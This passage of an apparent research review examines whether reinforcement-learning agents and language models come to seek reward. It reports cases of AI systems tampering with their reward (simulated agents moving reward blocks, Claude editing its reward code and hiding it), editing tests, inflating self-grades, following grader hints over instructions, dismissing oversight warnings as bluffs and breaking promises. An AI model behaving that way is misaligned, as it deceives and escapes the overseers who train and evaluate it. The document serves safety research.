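Gwern, a writer on machine learning, objects that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. Gwern argues that enough search corrects the network's errors, so the whole system converges on the true reward. When they are ahead, programs of this kind give up pieces or territory if that makes victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

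Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching for reward directly. He doesn't count AlphaZero as such a system because its network plays extremely well without search.

Gwern's examples show that these programs prioritize winning over keeping pieces, but not whether a program would choose a recorded reward of 1 over actually winning the game. In Go, winning and reward always coincide, and AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, none of which changes how the game is scored.

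Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out which option scores best when it chooses, while an amortized one relies on habits that scored well in the past. AIXI is purely direct, a policy trained with PPO is mostly amortized, and AlphaZero is a mixture. Millidge expects future systems to become more direct. Turner replies that direct optimization has not worked at scale, but it is easy to add to a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system then optimizes that score, even if the language model itself does not.

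Gwern also argues that Turner can't avoid the problem by limiting the claim to model-free methods, because these can produce policies that track reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network with memory can instead receive its past rewards as input and be trained while the reward keeps switching between levers. With its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch before changing to the other. REINFORCE can train both networks, but only the second adjusts its actions to the rewards it receives.

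This example limits Turner's argument because the training method alone doesn't determine what the policy does. But it depends on a policy that sees its rewards and on training in which attending to them increases reward. The levers also involve no task apart from earning reward, so the example can't show whether the network would choose the task or the reward if the two conflicted.

Conversely, even a method built around estimates of reward may fail to maximize it. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. In one experiment, the agent can do a task in simulation or for real. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of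 3.

Throughout training, Q-learning chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Its updates assume that it will be free to take the best action next, so it never accounts for the supervisor. One version of Sarsa, a related method that updates on the actions that actually occur, retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. An evolution strategy, which searches for policies by their total reward alone, found the most rewarding solution, which was to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

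These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning maximizes reward by definition. They are weaker evidence about motivation, because the Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward, and only its estimates are wrong. The experiment also didn't include REINFORCE or PPO.

### More varied training

In the 2022 essay, Turner also considered a system trained on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes would strengthen maze-solving. Turner replied that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

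*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, turns this possibility into a mathematical model. It sorts a policy's attempts in each training environment into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. Let q be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S the average reward such attempts earn, and L the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

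q · S + (1 − q) · L

Here q is the probability that the policy seeks reward, S is its "reward-seeking skill", and L is its "local skill". Following the gradient of expected reward changes the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to q(1 − q)(S − L). This rate is tiny if reward-seeking is very rare at first, and it falls to zero if local skill catches up with reward-seeking skill.

Reward-seeking skill and local skill both improve with practice, at rates the essay calls learnabilities. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if reward-seeking skill improves much faster.

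When a policy trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. If reasoning about reward carries over well and local skills hardly do, each added environment strengthens reward-seeking in all of them but improves local skill mostly in that one. The essay calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the "critical diversity". This number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical environments gave a similar pattern.

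*The behavioral selection model* makes the same argument informally. A collection of narrow drives offers no guidance in a new environment, while a model that can work out what the grader rewards can earn reward there immediately, and training will strengthen whatever led it to do so. But developers may use only a few types of grader, and then one narrow drive for each might be enough.

The mathematical result depends heavily on the assumptions that reward-seeking earns more reward on average and carries over to other environments at least as well as local skill does, which are two of the main points in dispute. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up the effects of different environments linearly, and assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a policy that does think about it. The author calls these assumptions strong and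 unrealistic. One commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over widely and is not reward-seeking, so varied training may simply favour general skills.

Even if the model is right, it predicts something weaker than the claim Turner denies. Its reward-seekers habitually reason about how to get reward, either for its own sake or for some other purpose, and the author says that such a reward-seeker might behave just as its developers intended. The model also doesn't account for policies that reconsider their own aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, names reflection and deliberation as the most important omissions from the earlier essay.

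*Physics of RL* argues that checking its model against existing training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could isolate the model's assumptions there. It proposes instead to train a language model until it reasons about reward fairly often, and then run reinforcement learning on one environment at a time and on several together. Researchers could then measure whether reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than local skill does, and whether more varied training lets it prevail even when it is rarer at the start.

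## Experiments on whether trained models seek reward

Language models often cheat on programming tests, and readers have asked Turner whether this refutes the 2022 essay. In the December 2025 follow-up, Turner answers that people use "reward hacking" to mean two things. One is specification gaming, such as writing code that returns a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem. The other is optimizing the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always gives the maximum. Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

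The line between specification gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. One commenter described a model that, when told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, not part of it. But Everitt and colleagues also count feeding false inputs to a reward function as tampering, so this distinction doesn't make the case specification gaming.

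Turner has also said what would prove the forecast wrong. Somebody would have to publish a result in which a trained system meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
2. It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximize reward.
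3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer requires only that a model reliably choose reward over the task, so a model could meet that definition without meeting the 2025 test.

### Agents that can move their own reward

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent cannot tamper with its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which it can. The simulator records the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block changes the reward for a single step, while moving the other also changes every later reward. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

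In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward shown by the blocks ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
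| Standard, with its reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Policy gradient, approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The penalty didn't stop this, because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which got past the detector in 46% of episodes.

This agent nearly meets Turner's 2022 definition. It gave up almost all the apples for a higher reward, and nobody had shown it how to tamper. Its tampering rate is above the 2025 threshold, although the rate varied by about 20 points between training runs. But collecting apples in a simulator is not a diverse set of tasks, and the agent learned by a form of Q-learning, whereas Turner's 2023 note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods. The result also fits Turner's warning about leaving a reward button within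 reach early in training. The agent may have just acquired a habit of carrying blocks. An experimenter would have to test whether it stopped moving them once doing so no longer raised its reward.

Tampering isn't always deliberate. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback intact. Even the agent whose reward was out of reach disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

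The two policy-gradient agents learned from approval, a score for how good an action is overall, and each tried to maximize only its next score. An agent of this kind has no reason to set up later chances to tamper, but Uesato and colleagues found that it would still grab a block that it happened to pass. Decoupled approval is meant to remove this temptation too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks for a score on the other, which the formula calls k. The update is

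Δθ = α · (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here δ(s, k) is the true approval for action k in state s, and c is the amount tampering adds to the score. Because the agent chose k independently of the action it carried out, c is unrelated to k and its effect averages to zero. In ordinary training, k is the action the agent carried out, so an action that raises c gets credit for the increase. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible k.

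This supports Turner's view of reward as a schedule for strengthening behaviour. The two policy-gradient agents had the same source of approval and could tamper with the same blocks, but they behaved differently because only one agent's update rule gave tampering credit for the inflated score.

### Language models with access to their reward

Turner's main evidence about language models is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, though they had never trained it to edit that code.

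According to Turner, the model edited its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper's count for the model trained on the full series is higher, at 45 of 32,768, and in seven of those 45 trials the model also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. The higher count is still only about 0.14% of trials, so the correction doesn't change Turner's conclusion. The result modestly supports the forecast, since a model might leave the code alone either because it doesn't care about reward or because it hasn't worked out that editing the code would increase its reward.

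In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) made tampering much easier. They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but their reward depended on the true quality of the answer. They trained the models with REINFORCE, so the experiment falls within the essay's scope.

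When Llama's grades for its own summaries of news articles were used as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 under ordinary training. The self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

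Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and the models did control their own reward. But they never had to choose between reward and the task, because they could answer well and still give themselves the top grade. Mistral did roughly this in arithmetic, inflating its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75. Llama's summaries probably got worse because training no longer rewarded good ones. Williams's one-number learner would also learn to output the top grade, even though it has no concept of reward.

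### Following hints about the grader

A model that does have a concept of reward might act on it even when it can't tamper. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests this by telling a model which number to output and hinting that odd numbers earn reward. It compares checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3 did.

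The late checkpoint followed the hint when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade" but ignored it when the name was "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever the prompt drew attention to. It could decode a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. When warned that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

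OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, used a similar task in a larger study published in July 2026. In one example, a late o3 checkpoint was supposed to give a random odd number, but stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the checkpoint answered 4.

Such a model puts apparent reward above its instructions, which resembles the choice in Turner's 2022 definition. But it doesn't try to change the reward, so the behaviour can't satisfy the 2025 test. Putting the hint in the prompt is also a problem, because the model may treat it as part of the task or as a trap.

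### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The main experiment in the July study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents shows an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies have no such behaviour to imitate.

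The documents set the grader against somebody else because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The measure of reward-seeking is then

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬f is its alternative, G is the grader and D is the opposing party. The first term is how often the copy that believes the grader prefers f uses f, and the second is how often the other copy uses f. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that serves users instead of the grader has a negative gap.

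Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four checkpoints from o3's training, using three neutral features of coding style and 14 coding tests. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three comparisons, each with a posterior probability of essentially 1. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python problems, but on a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

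They also tested honesty. To finish one coding task, a model needs a tool that it can unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse this. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
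|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening.

The 87% figure is more alarming, but the 9% figure is more relevant to Turner's definition. A model that breaks its promise gets both the finished task and the expected reward, so it doesn't have to choose between them. It does have to choose when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint then usually kept its promise, even though this left the task unfinished and the documents described leaders who wanted it done. That looks like choosing reward over the task, but the model may also have cared about keeping promises, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in both conditions. Even if the model was seeking reward, it did so by adapting to the grader, not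 by tampering with the reward signal.

The researchers checked their method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted, perhaps because its training had not fully worked.

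A harder check used two models from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. Redwood had trained them on coding problems, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly.

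Editing the tests that determine a model's reward comes close to meeting Turner's third condition, because it interferes with the reward process. But when Højmark and colleagues put the models back in a similar coding environment after the belief training, gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in 2% of attempts and Kimi in 13%. Those rates are far below 70%, and neither model had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward alone.

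### How far to trust the grader gap

The late o3 checkpoint may have favoured the grader partly because it remembered more about the grader, and a model that remembers only the grader's preference hasn't knowingly overruled its developers. In their reasoning on four of the coding tests, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what users or leaders wanted or what EU law required, and later checkpoints generally recalled the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only answers that recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still very probably grew. But on the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The promise-breaking test is less open to the objection about memory, since at least one transcript shows the model recalling the leaders' demand for honesty and breaking its promise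 anyway.

They also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. With this method they detected reward-seeking but didn't find that it increased during training. With a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one line to the prompt could turn a clear preference for the grader into a slight preference against it. They attribute this to models recognizing the test. But because the prompt method didn't show an increase, the evidence for one depends heavily on the document method, which took many rounds of adjustment to work reliably.

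All the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run and had not yet had safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that later training had uneven effects. Metagaming is the paper's term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario described in the prompt. On the test about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The model's motives may have changed on the first test, or it may have stopped voicing the same reasoning.

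Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in newer models from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished environments it could exploit from those it couldn't. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which is evidence that the representation helps it earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their study, notes that these findings concern awareness of graders and don't measure reward-seeking directly.

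### Reward as an end or a means

None of these experiments shows whether a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both a model that wants the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Only the first would count against Turner's claim that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake.

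Some people who read about the toy environment thought the late o3 checkpoint was the first kind, a model that cares only about reward in the current episode. One commenter argued that its open cheating suggests this, because a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't cheat where developers could notice and train the behaviour away.

One of the environment's creators disagreed, and argued that the checkpoint had little reason to hide misalignment because no training had penalized it for looking misaligned. It might also expect, probably correctly, that developers wouldn't respond to a silly exploit with retraining drastic enough to remove a deeper goal. And a model that first sought reward as a means could come to do so out of habit, without thinking about its original aim each time. The creator doubts that this particular model was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, but thinks we can't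 tell from the evidence which kind of reward-seeker it was.

The usual way to find out would be an honesty test, which offers the model a reward for revealing something that a schemer would want to hide. The creator found this impractical with the late checkpoint because almost any prompt that touched on reward made the model speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think, and its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.
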